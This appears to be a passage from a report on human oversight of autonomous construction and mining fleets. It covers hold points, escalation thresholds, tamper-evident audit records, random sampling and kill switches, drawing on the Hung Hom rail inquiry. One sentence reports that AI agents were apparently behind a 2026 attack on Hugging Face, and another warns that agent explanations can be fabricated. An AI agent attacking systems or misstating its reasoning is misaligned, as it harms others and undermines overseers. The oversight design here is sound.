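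Mines show a similar benefit. At BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia, the rate of haul truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the company introduced driverless trucks. This is evidence for automation and not directly for remote supervision, but inspectors on site would face some of the remaining danger, and every extra engineer driving around the pit adds to the risk. In 18 of the 53 incidents that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed, a vehicle with a driver entered an autonomous truck's path, and seven of these ended in a collision.

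Remote supervision also lets scarce specialists examine more sites. Suppose a ground engineer needs 30 minutes to examine a foundation and 90 minutes to travel to each site. In a ten-hour shift, the engineer could visit five sites in person, or examine 14 foundations remotely without exceeding 70% utilisation. With only two ground engineers, as in the worked case, this could mean that a foundation waits an hour instead of a day. The Hiroshima cockpit is designed to switch between several sites for a similar reason.

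Sensors can also catch things that people on site miss. Komatsu's *Are you ready?* (2022) describes a contractor in Wisconsin that mapped a large site with drones and found far more surplus fill than its plans allowed for. The designers adjusted the ground levels before anyone had to haul the surplus away. Komatsu sells remote management systems and chose a flattering example, but a survey of the whole site could plausibly reveal a surplus that is hard to see from the ground. Similarly, a machine that photographed every wall tie could give a more complete record than a weekly visit.

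Remote supervision should also be compared with how inspectors on site actually perform, since they can miss defects and disagree about how serious they are. For *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), the US Federal Highway Administration had 49 state bridge inspectors examine the same bridges. They rated the condition of each main part on a scale from 0 to 9, and on average a single part received four or five different ratings. Inspectors who looked closely at welds correctly reported cracks only about 4% of the time.

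Little published evidence directly compares remote with in-person building inspection. A project could run its own test by having one ground engineer judge 20 foundations on site while another judges the same ones from survey data and video. It would also need two engineers to judge some foundations independently on site, to measure how often engineers disagree even when both inspect in person.

Remote control rooms don't necessarily need more staff, as the Naruse Dam shows. Distance therefore need not slow routine control of repetitive work. It is unclear whether remote controllers notice as much as engineers on site, because 出石 and 浜本 report production and staffing but not missed defects.

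### What to keep on site

A mixed arrangement can leave most requests and routine monitoring to the remote reviewers. Engineers on site should keep the jobs that are much harder to do remotely.

The most important task on site is inspecting work that the next stage will hide, such as the bottom of an excavation or the steel in a foundation. The inspector should not report to whoever is responsible for keeping the machines busy, and should have the power to stop the work. Surveys and photographs can support the inspection, but someone should be free to scrape away loose soil or look behind the formwork.

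Someone also has to check the machines' map against the ground whenever a boundary, a route or the surface changes, though this person needn't be an engineer. In the drill incident, workers who happened to be nearby recognised the danger, so everyone on site should know how to reach the control room, and the control room should immediately answer any call to stop a machine.

Contractors in the ministry's survey listed further jobs that they expect people to keep doing on site, including repairs, refuelling, finishing work in tight spaces and judging danger across the whole site. Managers added dealing with local residents and taking responsibility after an accident. Some of these jobs may eventually go to machines, but a project that starts now needs people for them. (Legal requirements for site staff are a separate question.)

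These people have to be in addition to the remote team. If three of the twelve reviewers in the worked case moved to the site, the other nine would fall behind even without breaks, because they would have 5,400 minutes on duty between them and requests for help alone would take 6,000.

The remote reviewers should still spend some shifts on site, as the coal miners do underground, so that they know the ground and the people who call them. If the control room is 400 km away, this might mean a week on site every couple of months. The project would have to employ enough reviewers to cover for those who are away.

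## Which decisions should wait for a person's approval?

An inspector can examine a foundation only if the machines stop before covering it. The fleet in the worked case makes 30,000 recorded decisions per shift, so it can stop for very few of them. Construction contracts already handle a smaller version of this problem by listing, before work starts, the steps that must wait for approval.

### Hold points and witness points

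Australia's road and bridge rules are a useful example because they are public and detailed. *ATS 1120 Quality Management Requirements*, a model specification from Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, requires contractors to write inspection and test plans. For each stage of a job, a plan sets out how and how often to test the work, what result counts as a pass, who is responsible for accepting the work, and where the hold points and witness points are.

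At a hold point, someone authorised by the client must either release the next activity or give reasons for refusing. At a witness point, the contractor only has to notify the client's representative, who may come and watch. The notice period is one working day unless the contract sets another. Once it expires, the work may go ahead even if no one came.

If nobody replies, work waits at a hold point but continues at a witness point. An autonomous fleet needs both, because a project that used only hold points would spend much of its time waiting for people who had no objection.

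### Steel before concrete

Suppose machines have placed the steel bars for a bridge wall and are ready to pour the concrete. The bars must sit at the right depth, because the concrete over them (the "cover") protects them from rust. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *MRTS71 Reinforcing Steel* (2025) allows the cover in a wall like this to be at most 5 mm thinner or 10 mm thicker than the drawings show. The bars must also be free of mud, oil and loose rust. These things are easy to check before the pour and very hard to check afterwards.

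The contractor's quality manager must be satisfied that the work complies before asking for a release, so the client's reviewer should not be the first person to look for mistakes. The contractor then submits its evidence. Austroads' *ATS 5320 Placement of Concrete* requires proof that the steel, formwork and concrete mix comply, that the forms are clean and that the weather will be suitable. The pour cannot begin until the reviewer has studied the evidence, inspected the steel if necessary, and released the hold point. If the reviewer does not release it, they explain what is wrong.

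The hold applies to the supply of concrete as well as its placement. This is sensible because concrete starts to harden on the way to the site, so a reviewer who is still deciding when the trucks arrive must either rush the decision or waste the load. Stopping partway through the pour is also expensive, because after a break of more than 45 minutes the contractor must form a proper joint or replace the concrete already laid.

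Reviewers need notice, and the required amount varies. Lake Macquarie City Council in New South Wales requires four working hours' notice before concrete covers the steel in a road base, while Mackay Regional Council in Queensland requires a written request 48 hours before a hold point. If a contract sets no period, Austroads allows the reviewer ten working days, starting when the evidence is complete. An autonomous fleet might reach the next step within minutes, so its planning software should request the release when it schedules the pour rather than when the last bar is in place.

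If a contractor pours without a release, the client can make it remove part of the work for inspection and pay for this, even if the steel turns out to be perfect. The contractor remains responsible for the work after a release and must correct any defect the reviewer missed.

### A rule for sorting decisions

Other specifications put hold points at similar stages. MoDOT, Missouri's transport department, has one before road builders cover the graded ground with rock, and another after each layer of the road base. The Northern Territory Government requires approval of the surface under a bridge foundation before a thin layer of concrete covers it. These examples suggest that a step should wait for approval if it is costly to reverse, hides earlier work or affects many later steps.

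The last condition covers some decisions that involve no digging or pouring. Austroads has a hold point for the contractor's written plan for concrete work, because a mistake in the plan could spoil every pour. The machines' map on an autonomous site is similar. Moving a boundary on it takes seconds and is easy to undo, but every machine nearby will act on the change.

| Decision | Costly to reverse? | Hides earlier work? | Affects many later steps? | Treatment |
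|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where a truck waits | no | no | no | no approval |
| Digging a shallow trench in open ground | slightly | no | no | witness point |
| Digging beside a finished wall in a new order | yes | no | yes | hold point |
| Pouring concrete over steel | yes | yes | yes | hold point |
| Moving a boundary on the machines' map | no | no | yes | hold point |
| Adding a layer to an embankment | somewhat | yes | yes | one hold point per section of each layer |

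The embankment shows how a project can apply the rule without stopping constantly. Every pass of a roller affects what lies beneath it, but nobody needs to approve each pass. Austroads divides work into lots, which are parts built under uniform conditions with materials of the same quality. A reviewer can release an entire lot based on its test results. The lot must be uniform, however, because if half of it was compacted in the rain, an average result could hide the wet half.

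### When routine work needs a person

Hold points cover decisions that planners can foresee. For the rest, a project needs escalation rules, which determine when a machine must pass a decision to a person. Foster describes the choice as a balance between the cost of interrupting people and the risk of letting the machine act alone. A rough version of that balance is:

chance of error above which asking is worthwhile = cost of asking ÷ cost of the error

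Suppose each approval request costs £20 in reviewer time and lost production. If sending a truck to the wrong place would cost £200, the machine should request approval when the chance of error is above 10%. For burying a drain, where a mistake would cost £20,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the reviewer always corrects the error. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, each request prevents half as much loss, so the thresholds double.

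The formula needs an estimate of the chance of error, and many machines' software produces a confidence score that could supply one. But a score of 95% is useful only if the machine is right about 95% of the time when it gives that score. The project team should test this on site, because dust or unfamiliar soil could make the scores too high.

A machine should wait for a person's approval when the situation is new, as well as when its confidence is low, because software can report high confidence and still be wrong about something it has never encountered. Examples include reaching a type of soil that wasn't in its trials or starting work after a software update. Lake Macquarie's specification has a similar safeguard for ordinary contractors, who must lay a trial section of road base, and replace it if it fails, before the main work begins.

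Departure from the plan is the easiest trigger to measure. If an excavator has dug 10 cm too deep, software can detect the error by comparing a survey with the design. Under Austroads' rules, finding a defect in the work creates a new hold point, which lasts until the client accepts the contractor's proposed remedy. Small departures that add up, such as layers that a roller leaves slightly loose, need a separate rule. The project could refer the work to a person when the average over ten layers drifts, even if every layer passes.

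Every escalation also needs a time limit and a default in case nobody answers. A truck that can't classify a rock can stay where it is or take another approved route. If a request is still unanswered after, say, ten minutes, it should go to a second reviewer and then to the shift manager. At a hold point, the default should always be to wait. If silence counted as approval, the most work would go ahead unchecked when the reviewers were busiest, such as during a storm.

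### A time budget for twelve reviewers

The twelve reviewers in the worked case have 5,040 usable minutes per shift. At the original rate of one request per machine every two hours, answering requests for help would take 6,000 minutes, leaving no time for approvals. The project can therefore use staged approval only if it first cuts the number of requests.

If better planning and escalation rules cut requests to one per machine per shift, 300 requests take 1,200 minutes at four minutes each. The project also has 200 hold points per shift, or one for every 150 recorded decisions. At ten minutes each, these take another 2,000 minutes, which leaves 1,840 minutes for surges, random checks and anything that takes longer than planned.

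The next table shows what happens if managers add hold points. The last column assumes reviewers keep the 1,840 minutes for other work and fit all the approvals into the original 2,000.

| Hold points per shift | Minutes needed at 10 each | Minutes left for other work | Minutes per approval if other work is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,000 | 1,840 | 10 |
| 300 | 3,000 | 840 | 6.7 |
| 400 | 4,000 | –160 | 5 |
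| 800 | 8,000 | –4,160 | 2.5 |

Doubling the hold points to 400 would take 160 minutes more than the reviewers have. They could give up random checks and still fall slightly behind, or they could halve the time for each approval to five minutes, which may be enough to confirm that the documents are there but not to study them. At 800 hold points, most approvals would be little more than signatures, and approval fatigue would probably make them worse. A manager who adds a hold point after every mishap can therefore make the existing ones less effective.

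Specialists may run out of time before the team as a whole does. The two ground engineers have 840 usable minutes between them, enough for 84 approvals at ten minutes each if they do nothing else. If half of the 200 hold points concern soil, the engineers are 160 minutes short. The project could train other reviewers to approve simple earthworks, or spread the soil approvals over more days.

Some decisions also need more than ten minutes. If 20 of the hold points are foundations that take 30 minutes each, reviewing them takes 400 minutes more than budgeted. The reserve can cover this if managers haven't already used it to approve truck routes.

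### Britain's building gateways

England has used staged approval for tall residential buildings since 2023, as part of reforms after the Grenfell Tower fire. At gateway 1, planners consider fire safety before granting planning permission. At gateway 2, the Building Safety Regulator must approve the detailed design before construction begins. At gateway 3, the regulator checks the finished building before residents move in. Major work on existing tall buildings also needs approval before it starts.

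By law, the regulator has 12 weeks to decide whether construction of a new building can begin, and eight weeks to decide on work to an existing building or a completion certificate. Applicants can agree to an extension. If the regulator misses the deadline without an agreed extension, the application isn't automatically approved, but the applicant can ask the government to decide.

Actual waits have been much longer. In August 2025, the median wait for new buildings was 43 weeks, according to Housing Today (2026). The table below combines this figure with others from FIS (2026), a trade body for interior contractors, and the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026). The 2026 columns cover periods of about 12 weeks ending on the dates shown.

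| Application | Legal limit | Median in 2025 | Median to 1 August 2026 | Median to 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings | 12 weeks | 43 weeks (August) | 22 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Safety repairs to existing buildings | 8 weeks | 44 weeks (November) | 34 weeks | 32 weeks |
| Internal refurbishment | 8 weeks | – | 32 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Completion (gateway 3) | 8 weeks | – | – | 21 weeks |

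Progress was uneven, and the median wait for a decision on safety repairs rose from 36 to 46 weeks in spring 2026, according to the roofing contractors' federation (NFRC, 2026). The federation attributes the delays partly to pressure on the regulator's resources. Many applications also lacked details about the design, the fire strategy or how the builder would control the work. Between May and August, the regulator made 340 decisions, while 300 other applications were invalid or withdrawn.

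The regulator originally assembled a team of specialists from several organisations for each case, and a large backlog built up. In August 2025, a new innovation unit took over applications for new buildings. The regulator also began sending applications to outside suppliers in batches. Glover reports in *Building Safety Regulator reports strong Gateway 2 approval numbers* that suppliers take a median of four weeks to return a full assessment. This suggests that the technical review is only a small part of the total wait.

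If cases arrive and leave at about the same rate, the number in progress equals the number arriving each week multiplied by the number of weeks each one takes. The Building Safety Regulator (2026) uses this calculation. In the autumn, it received 39 applications a week for internal refurbishment and took a median of 30 weeks to decide them, which implies about 1,170 in progress. The actual number was 1,116. To shorten the queue without a drop in arrivals, a regulator has to decide cases faster.

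The same formula applies to the worked case. Two hundred hold points in 600 minutes is one every three minutes. If each release takes 30 minutes, including the wait, about ten jobs are on hold at any time. If it takes three hours, the number rises to about 60, which leaves many machines idle.

Reviewers would also spend time on submissions with incomplete evidence. Last summer, about 47% of applications to the regulator were invalid or withdrawn. If reviewers rejected submissions at the same rate, they would have to receive roughly 377 to get 200 complete ones. At three minutes per rejection, the other 177 would take about 530 minutes, more than a quarter of the reserve. Software could catch most missing documents before a person opens the file.

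It is less clear whether the regulator still checks designs as carefully now that it is faster. It approved 39% of applications for new buildings in August 2025 and 95% in the 12 weeks to November 2026. Better applications and more contact with applicants could explain the rise, but so could pressure to approve more homes. Nobody can yet judge the checks by the finished buildings, because no new building that passed gateway 2 has reached final assessment at gateway 3.

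### Pressure from waiting machines

Hold points can put pressure on reviewers to approve. When a line of machines is idle and each minute costs money, a reviewer may sign off without checking the work.

A railway project in Hong Kong suggests that this danger is real. The rail operator, MTR, couldn't find 357 of 572 inspection forms for the tunnels and sidings at Hung Hom station. Its managing director said site staff reported approving work in a rush and being unable to get the documents afterwards, but he had no proof of this. A lawmaker who used to run a railway rejected the explanation in the South China Morning Post's *Construction on Hong Kong’s Sha Tin-Central rail link allowed to proceed*. He argued that suppliers would not have released materials without the forms, and suspected that someone had deleted the forms.

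The inspections didn't ensure that the steel was properly connected, whatever happened to the forms. In the north approach tunnel, where 43 of 59 forms were missing, a public inquiry heard that a significant amount of the steel at three joints was badly connected or not connected, the South China Morning Post reported. At the station itself, government experts later estimated that 8.9% of the couplers, the threaded sleeves that join steel bars, were unconnected, according to Yau and Tsang. Yau reported from the inquiry that MTR staff had compiled a checklist of couplers in June 2018 and dated it February 2017.

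One remedy is to make it impossible to go ahead without approval. Foster recommends enforcing important limits through a small, trusted mechanism outside the software that plans an agent's actions. On a building site, the concrete plant could reject any order that lacks a valid release code. This would prevent a pour without approval, but someone could still approve one carelessly.

To reduce careless approvals, the project has to make refusals less disruptive. Planners can include reviewing time in the schedule, as Austroads requires contractors to do, and give machines other work while they wait. A reviewer is under less pressure when an excavator can move to the next trench than when it must sit idle. Reviewers, like the inspectors on site, should be independent of production. The project can also plant errors to check whether reviewers catch fewer mistakes when the queue is long.

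Reviewers in the nuclear industry can refuse approval even when delay is very expensive. The standard licence conditions for British nuclear sites let the Office for Nuclear Regulation require its consent before construction moves to the next stage. In France, the nuclear regulator's inspectors repeatedly found faults in the steel reinforcement at the Flamanville 3 reactor, and in May 2008 the regulator made the owner, EDF, stop pouring concrete for safety-related structures for about three weeks.

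The operator of the Vogtle nuclear plant, in the US state of Georgia, had to show that the first new reactor there met almost 400 acceptance criteria before it could load fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) directly inspected only some of the work covered by these criteria and relied on the operator's documents for the rest. Its inspectors still found in 2021 that the operator had failed to deal promptly with safety-related cables that were too close to others. The NRC didn't clear the reactor to load fuel until August 2022.

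These regulators have specialist staff, legal powers and no stake in finishing on time. The reactors were also years late, for many reasons besides inspections, so most contractors would not want to treat every trench this way. The reviewers in the worked case have time to do it for a few decisions. If they spent an hour instead of ten minutes on each of the 12 riskiest hold points in a shift, they would use 600 more minutes and still have 1,240 of their 1,840 minutes in reserve.

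## What records let people check decisions afterwards?

Even with 200 hold points per shift, the machines in the worked case make about 29,800 recorded decisions that nobody approves in advance. People can check those decisions only afterwards, and only if the project has kept an audit trail, which is a protected, time-stamped record of each decision, the evidence for it and who made it.

### Reconstructing one decision

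Suppose an autonomous roller is compacting one layer of an embankment. Its instructions call for eight passes, or fewer if the soil is stiff enough. It stops after six because its vibration sensor shows the target stiffness. A month later the surface above has sunk, and an engineer wants to know why.

| What the record should hold | In this example | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | eight passes, or fewer at the target stiffness | the planner set the target too low |
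| Sensor data | stiffness, position, moisture, layer thickness | a dry crust made the soil seem stiffer than it was |
| Software version | the version running on the roller that day | an update had changed the stopping rule |
| Options rejected | two more passes | requesting a person's advice wasn't among the options |
| Human approval | who released the layer, when, and what was on the screen | the reviewer released it before the test result arrived |
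| Measured result | density of the soil in a test hole | the layer was sound and the fault lies deeper |

Each of these causes has a different remedy. If one roller's sensor was faulty, only that roller's layers are suspect, but if the planner's target was too low, every layer built to that target is suspect. The software version is easy to leave out of the record, but without it the contractor can't list the other layers that the same stopping rule affected.

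Sensor data takes up the most storage. Saving one minute of video around each recorded decision would produce 500 hours of footage per shift, compared with 3,000 hours if each of the 300 machines recorded continuously with one camera. But a roller that fails to detect a wet patch makes no decision about it, so the project should also log positions and basic readings continuously.

### Protecting the record

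The clocks on every machine and every reviewer's computer need to agree. If a concrete pump's clock runs five minutes fast, a pour that began before the approval may appear to have begun after it. The system should store both when each event happened and when its entry arrived. A long gap between the two is a sign that someone wrote the entry well after the event.

A common way to detect changes to records is to compute a short code, called a hash, from each one. Changing even one digit of a record changes its hash. If each record also contains the previous record's hash, anyone who changes an old record must recompute every later hash to hide the change. Whoever controls the whole archive could still do this, so the contractor should send the client the latest hash at the end of each shift.

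Hashes and consecutive numbering protect a record only after someone has made it. ICAC, Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission, lists altered records, destroyed records and duplicated photographs among the risks in site inspection. Hashes expose altered records, and consecutive numbering helps to expose destroyed ones. But if someone submits an old photograph as new, it would still get a valid hash.

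A software fault that corrupts a machine's decisions could also corrupt its log, and a fire could destroy both the machine and the log. Each machine should therefore send its records to a separate archive and keep its own copy until the archive confirms receipt. The machines should be able to add records to the archive but not change or delete them.

A system's own explanation of what it did is weak evidence. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on language models are prone to fabricating answers and often misstate their confidence, so a fluent explanation of why a machine stopped compacting may not give the real reason. Simpler control software has a related problem, because the roller's report that the soil was stiff enough depends on the same sensor that made it stop.

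A sand replacement test can show that soil is loose even if the roller's sensor recorded otherwise, because it measures density independently. A technician digs a small hole in the soil layer, weighs the soil removed, and finds the hole's volume by filling it with sand of known density.

### The missing forms at Hung Hom

Missing records can be very expensive to replace, as they were when Hong Kong extended Hung Hom Station. Figures in the *Final Report of Commission of Inquiry into the Construction Works* (Hartmann and Hansford, 2020) add up to 764 unavailable inspection forms out of the 1,479 required. The forms covered two hold points, one after workers had fixed the steel and one just before the concrete pour.

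| Structure | Inspection | Forms required | Forms unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| North approach tunnels | steel | 64 | 43 (67%) |
| North approach tunnels | before the pour | 59 | 46 (78%) |
| South approach tunnels | steel | 42 | 19 (45%) |
| South approach tunnels | before the pour | 44 | 17 (39%) |
| Train sidings | steel | 659 | 372 (56%) |
| Train sidings | before the pour | 611 | 267 (44%) |

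Staff had never filled in many of these forms. An engineer at the contractor, Leighton, told the inquiry that the forms required a three-colour photocopier and were hard to correct. Engineers instead requested inspections by telephone or WhatsApp and promised to send the paperwork later. A manager at the rail operator, MTR, knew about the backlog by May 2015, but the inspections continued without forms. Leighton's project director said his company would have found the staff to complete the forms if MTR had refused to inspect without them. A contractor using autonomous machines can enforce a similar rule by setting the planning software to withhold the next layer until the record for the previous one is complete.

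There were no forms for the original construction of four joints in the north approach tunnels, where Leighton had ordered bars with the wrong thread for some of the couplers. A Leighton engineer was sure he had inspected the steel in three of the joints with an MTR engineer, who denied it and suggested two colleagues who might have been there instead. One of them also denied it, and the other couldn't remember.

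Records that staff reconstructed afterwards were worse than none. In June 2018, MTR told the government that about 23,500 couplers joined the station's upper slab to its walls, but builders had used continuous bars in place of many of them. Staff who reconstructed the checklists from photographs did not account for this, and recorded nonexistent couplers as correctly installed.

MTR then had to establish by other means whether the structures complied. Photographs, site diaries and messages provided evidence for nearly all the essential inspections of the approach tunnels, but they could not do the same for the sidings. Hartmann and Hansford accept photographs only as supporting evidence, because a picture can show work under way but not that anyone inspected it properly.

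Engineers allowed for the remaining uncertainty by assuming that the structures were weaker than designed. They deducted 35% of the strength where couplers had replaced overlapping bars. About 150 metres of wall in the sidings wasn't strong enough after that deduction, so MTR had to strengthen it. The engineers also assumed that some other bars, which workers had drilled into place, added no strength, because nobody could find the records of their pull-out tests.

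At the station, a task force broke open the concrete to examine randomly chosen couplers. It obtained 90 valid measurements from the upper slab and concluded, with 95% confidence, that up to 36.6% of the connections there could be defective. Working backwards from that figure, about 25 of the 90, or 28%, probably failed. The upper limit is about nine percentage points higher because a small sample can understate the true defect rate by chance.

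The task force used ultrasound to measure how far each bar went into its coupler, but when the police measured some bars directly, they found serious discrepancies between the two sets of measurements. The engineers responded by allowing a tolerance of 3 mm.

Three of the four independent structural engineers believed the structures were safe without strengthening, but the fourth disagreed. If the three were right, much of the extra work was needed only because nobody could prove the structures were strong enough. Complete records might have settled the argument without anyone having to break open the concrete.

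### From paper forms to laser scans

MTR has since moved its forms to an online platform. The Hong Kong government also requires digital supervision records on public works. *Digital Works Supervision System (DWSS)*, a page by the software supplier yonyou, says the requirement first covered projects above HK$300 million that began after 1 April 2020. Another supplier, Novade, gives a later threshold of HK$30 million for contracts tendered from April 2023. The 2020 date came only weeks after the inquiry's final report, so the government must have planned the change before the report came out, though the inquiry's hearings may have influenced it.

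In yonyou's version, each inspection form gets a unique number automatically, and staff can submit, reject, track and countersign it on a phone. Staff no longer need to photocopy forms, and a missing form is easier to notice, but an inspector can still sign without checking. The Development Bureau's *Data Standardisation Report for DWSS* (2023) sets common data requirements, which should help software read records from different contractors.

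The government's newest requirement adds measurements. The Development Bureau's *Co-supervision Platform for Smart Construction Management* (2026) requires a laser scanning platform for public works contracts above HK$400 million that go to tender from 1 April 2026. Scanners on poles, cranes or drones repeatedly measure the shape of the site, so someone elsewhere can check a structure's dimensions or the position of its steel. If the project keeps the scans, a reviewer can still make these checks after the concrete is poured. Contractors, consultants and government departments share the platform, which should make it harder for one of them to change a record without the others noticing.

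The bureau describes the scans as reasonably accurate for common site use and its pilot projects as promising, but gives no error rates. The main defect in the station was in how far bars went into their couplers, which a laser can't measure. The bureau presents the platform partly as a way to choose where to inspect more closely, which seems about right.

### The golden thread

In Britain, a tall residential building has one digital record, known as the "golden thread", for its whole life. Capsticks' *Delivering the Golden Thread* (2024) traces the idea to Judith Hackitt's 2018 review of building regulations and fire safety. The Building Safety Act 2022 made the record a legal requirement. Welsh Government guidance applies it to buildings of at least seven storeys or 18 metres that contain a home, a hospital, a care home or a children's home.

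*Implementing the golden thread for higher-risk buildings under the Building Safety Act* (Lockhart and Hayes, 2026) describes the golden thread as all the information needed to demonstrate compliance and manage safety risks. During construction it includes the approved drawings, the fire and emergency file and the plans for controlling the work, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Building Safety Act the golden thread of information*. An applicant for the gateway 3 completion certificate must state that whoever will be responsible for the finished building has received a copy of this information.

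That person then adds the results of later inspections and equipment tests to the record. Specification Online's *Government to take next steps on Golden Thread after consultation with industry* (2023) explains that they belong there because the building's safety case relies on them. At Hung Hom, by contrast, MTR's rules allowed staff to destroy the inspection forms as soon as the project was complete.

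BIMplus' *CLC publishes golden thread of information guidance* reports that the information also has to be understandable. At 30,000 decisions per shift, the autonomous fleet in the worked case would generate 7.5 million records in 250 shifts, and few building managers could find anything useful among them. The project could keep the full machine logs until the period for claiming defects ends, and put only final measurements, approvals and every design change in the permanent record. The couplers that didn't exist show why the permanent record should include design changes.

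### What a random sample can find

A complete archive is useful only if someone reads it. After answering requests and approving hold points, the twelve reviewers in the worked case have 1,840 minutes left. If no surge uses up that time, they can check 460 decisions at four minutes each, or 1.5% of the total. The chance that random checks find at least one fault is:

chance of a find = 1 − (1 − fault rate × share of faults recognised)^number of checks

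| Faulty decisions among 30,000 | Chance of drawing at least one | Chance of a find if reviewers recognise 70% of the faults they see |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (1%) | 99% | 96% |
| 30 (0.1%) | 37% | 28% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.1% |

Sampling is therefore good at detecting a widespread problem but very unlikely to catch a single mistake. If there were 300 faults, a sample would contain only four or five of them on average. People would know that something was wrong, but they would still have to search for the rest.

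If reviewers find no faults in the 460 decisions, the fault rate could still be as high as about 0.65%, since at that rate one sample in 20 would contain no faults. (Dividing three by the number of decisions checked gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.) In a fleet this size, 0.65% is 195 faulty decisions per shift. If reviewers recognise only 70% of faults, the limit rises to about 0.93%, or 280 decisions. A manager who reports that an audit found no faults should also report this limit.

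The 70% catch rate is an assumption, but the project can measure the actual rate by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Planting five for each reviewer would use 60 of the 460 checks. If the reviewers caught 42 of the 60, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 80%, so the project should combine the results of several shifts to narrow that range.

The sample also has to come from a list of all the decisions the machines made, not just from the surviving records, and a missing record should count as a fault. Someone who sampled the surviving forms at Hung Hom would have learned nothing about the half that were missing.

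A record can show whether a roller followed its rule, but not whether the soil is dense. Checking density means testing the ground, which takes much longer than four minutes. Suppose technicians test 20 random spots per shift. If all 20 pass, up to 14% of the embankment could still be loose. After 15 shifts without a failure, that upper limit falls to 1%, provided the soil, machines and software haven't changed.

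### Weighting the sample

A truck that waits in the wrong place matters much less than a loose layer under a road, so reviewers shouldn't spread their checks evenly. Suppose 600 of the 30,000 decisions affect work that the machines will soon cover. The reviewers could check 300 of these and 160 of the other 29,400. A single fault among the 600 would then have a 50% chance of being in the sample, compared with 1.5% if the same 460 checks were spread evenly. If 1% of the other decisions were faulty, the chance of sampling at least one of those faults would fall from 99% to 80%.

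The independent engineers at Hung Hom similarly wanted the task force to shift its effort to the top of the east wall, where the connections mattered. They agreed that there was no point in opening up more of the upper slab's underside, because the couplers there had little structural importance.

Some checks should stay random because people can be wrong about where the danger lies. The Hung Hom inquiry began with reports that workers had cut the threads off steel bars, which turned out to affect at most 2% to 3% of the threaded bars. The random openings revealed how common a different defect was, bars that workers hadn't screwed in far enough.

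Predictable checks are also easy to prepare for. The government's monitoring consultant at Hung Hom gave notice of its "surprise checks" because its contract required it to. A project with autonomous machines should draw its random sample of decisions only after the shift's records are archived, so that neither the contractor nor the software can treat those decisions differently from the rest.

Reviewers should sample every group of decisions, even the groups that seem harmless. The Hung Hom task force opened nothing for inspection in one area of the station, so the engineers had to assume that area had the highest defect rate they had calculated elsewhere, 68.3%.

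### How soon someone finds the fault

The cost of a fault depends heavily on the detection delay, the time between the fault and its discovery. If a reviewer finds a loose layer before the next one goes on, the roller can make two more passes, but once the road is finished, someone has to dig up the road to fix it.

People don't always find the cause of a visible fault quickly. MTR noticed water seeping into one of the badly connected Hung Hom joints within about two weeks of the joint's completion in August 2017. Leighton tried more than once to seal the leak, and didn't chip away the concrete and find the loose bars until February 2018. Delays also occur in purely digital work. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was attacked in July 2026, and the AI company OpenAI concluded about a week after the attack ended that its own agents were probably responsible.

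If the fault rate is a steady 0.1% and reviewers recognise 70% of the faults they check, they would take between three and four shifts, on average, to find the first fault using the random sample in the worked case. If the machines add a layer to the embankment every shift, the earliest faulty layer would by then be under two or three others. Reviewers can shorten the delay by starting with the work that the machines will cover soonest, and by checking more decisions in the hours after a software update.

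Once reviewers find a fault, they need to search for others with the same cause. Checking all of one machine's decisions for a shift would take 400 minutes, so the 1,840 minutes of review time would cover four machines. If the fault came from a software version on 100 machines, checking their 10,000 decisions would take 40,000 minutes, or about eight full shifts for all twelve reviewers. It would probably be faster to withdraw that version and send technicians to test the ground.

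## How do kill switches work, and when is stopping dangerous?

Finding a faulty roller or software version is most useful if someone can stop the machines before they repeat the fault. A kill switch is any control that lets a person halt a machine, a zone or a whole fleet. When a machine stops or loses contact, it goes into its safe state, the condition chosen to do the least harm. A truck on a level road can stand still with its brakes on, but a crane with a beam in the air needs a different safe state.

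### From the machine's sensors to the planning desk

The fastest stops are automatic. Komatsu's driverless haul trucks detect other vehicles with radar and lasers and slow down or stop when necessary, according to Komatsu's *Autonomous haulage system*. At the mine the BBC visited, vehicles with drivers also transmit their positions, and the driverless trucks keep clear of a virtual bubble around each one.

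The next type of kill switch is a stop button on the machine or within reach of people working nearby, who can press it without first explaining the danger to anyone. NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes a 2019 collision in which a semi-autonomous bulldozer pushed an excavator for about 14 seconds. The excavator's driver had to use the radio, but other radio traffic blocked the call. By the time the driver got through on another channel, the bulldozer had stopped by itself because its tracks had been slipping for five seconds, which its software treated as a fault.

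A zone stop halts every machine in an area. After the collision, the Wilpinjong mine in New South Wales began requiring everyone who enters the bulldozers' area to carry a portable device that stops all bulldozers within 400 metres. The area was about 300 by 135 metres at the time of the collision, so one press anywhere in an area that size would stop them all. Zone controls can also keep machines out, but people have to remember to use them. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote an earlier study of a mine where driverless trucks entered work areas that drivers had forgotten to lock on the system.

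A fleet stop halts all the autonomous machines. In the mine the BBC visited, every vehicle has a red emergency button that can stop the autonomous system. Mines also stop fleets as a precaution. After an autonomous drill hit a parked vehicle in 2018, one mine kept its other autonomous drills inactive while it tested their hazard detection. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, recommends procedures for isolating all or part of the autonomous area and for shutting down the machines.

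A stop command sent by radio can't reach a machine that has lost contact, so the machine also needs to stop automatically if a regular signal doesn't arrive within a set time. With a limit of two seconds, a machine moving at 2 metres a second travels 4 metres before it reacts. A shorter limit reduces that distance but causes more unnecessary stops where coverage is poor. New European Union rules (EUR-Lex, 2026) require this kind of automatic stop for remote-controlled machines. They will apply from 20 January 2027, according to The Art of Service's *EU Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230)*.

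The slowest method is to withdraw permission to begin new tasks. Each machine finishes what it is doing and then waits. The Wilpinjong bulldozers had a version of this. After 12 passes without intervention, they could not continue until the operator reconnected. This method suits problems people can see coming, such as a storm an hour away.

### What happens when someone presses the button

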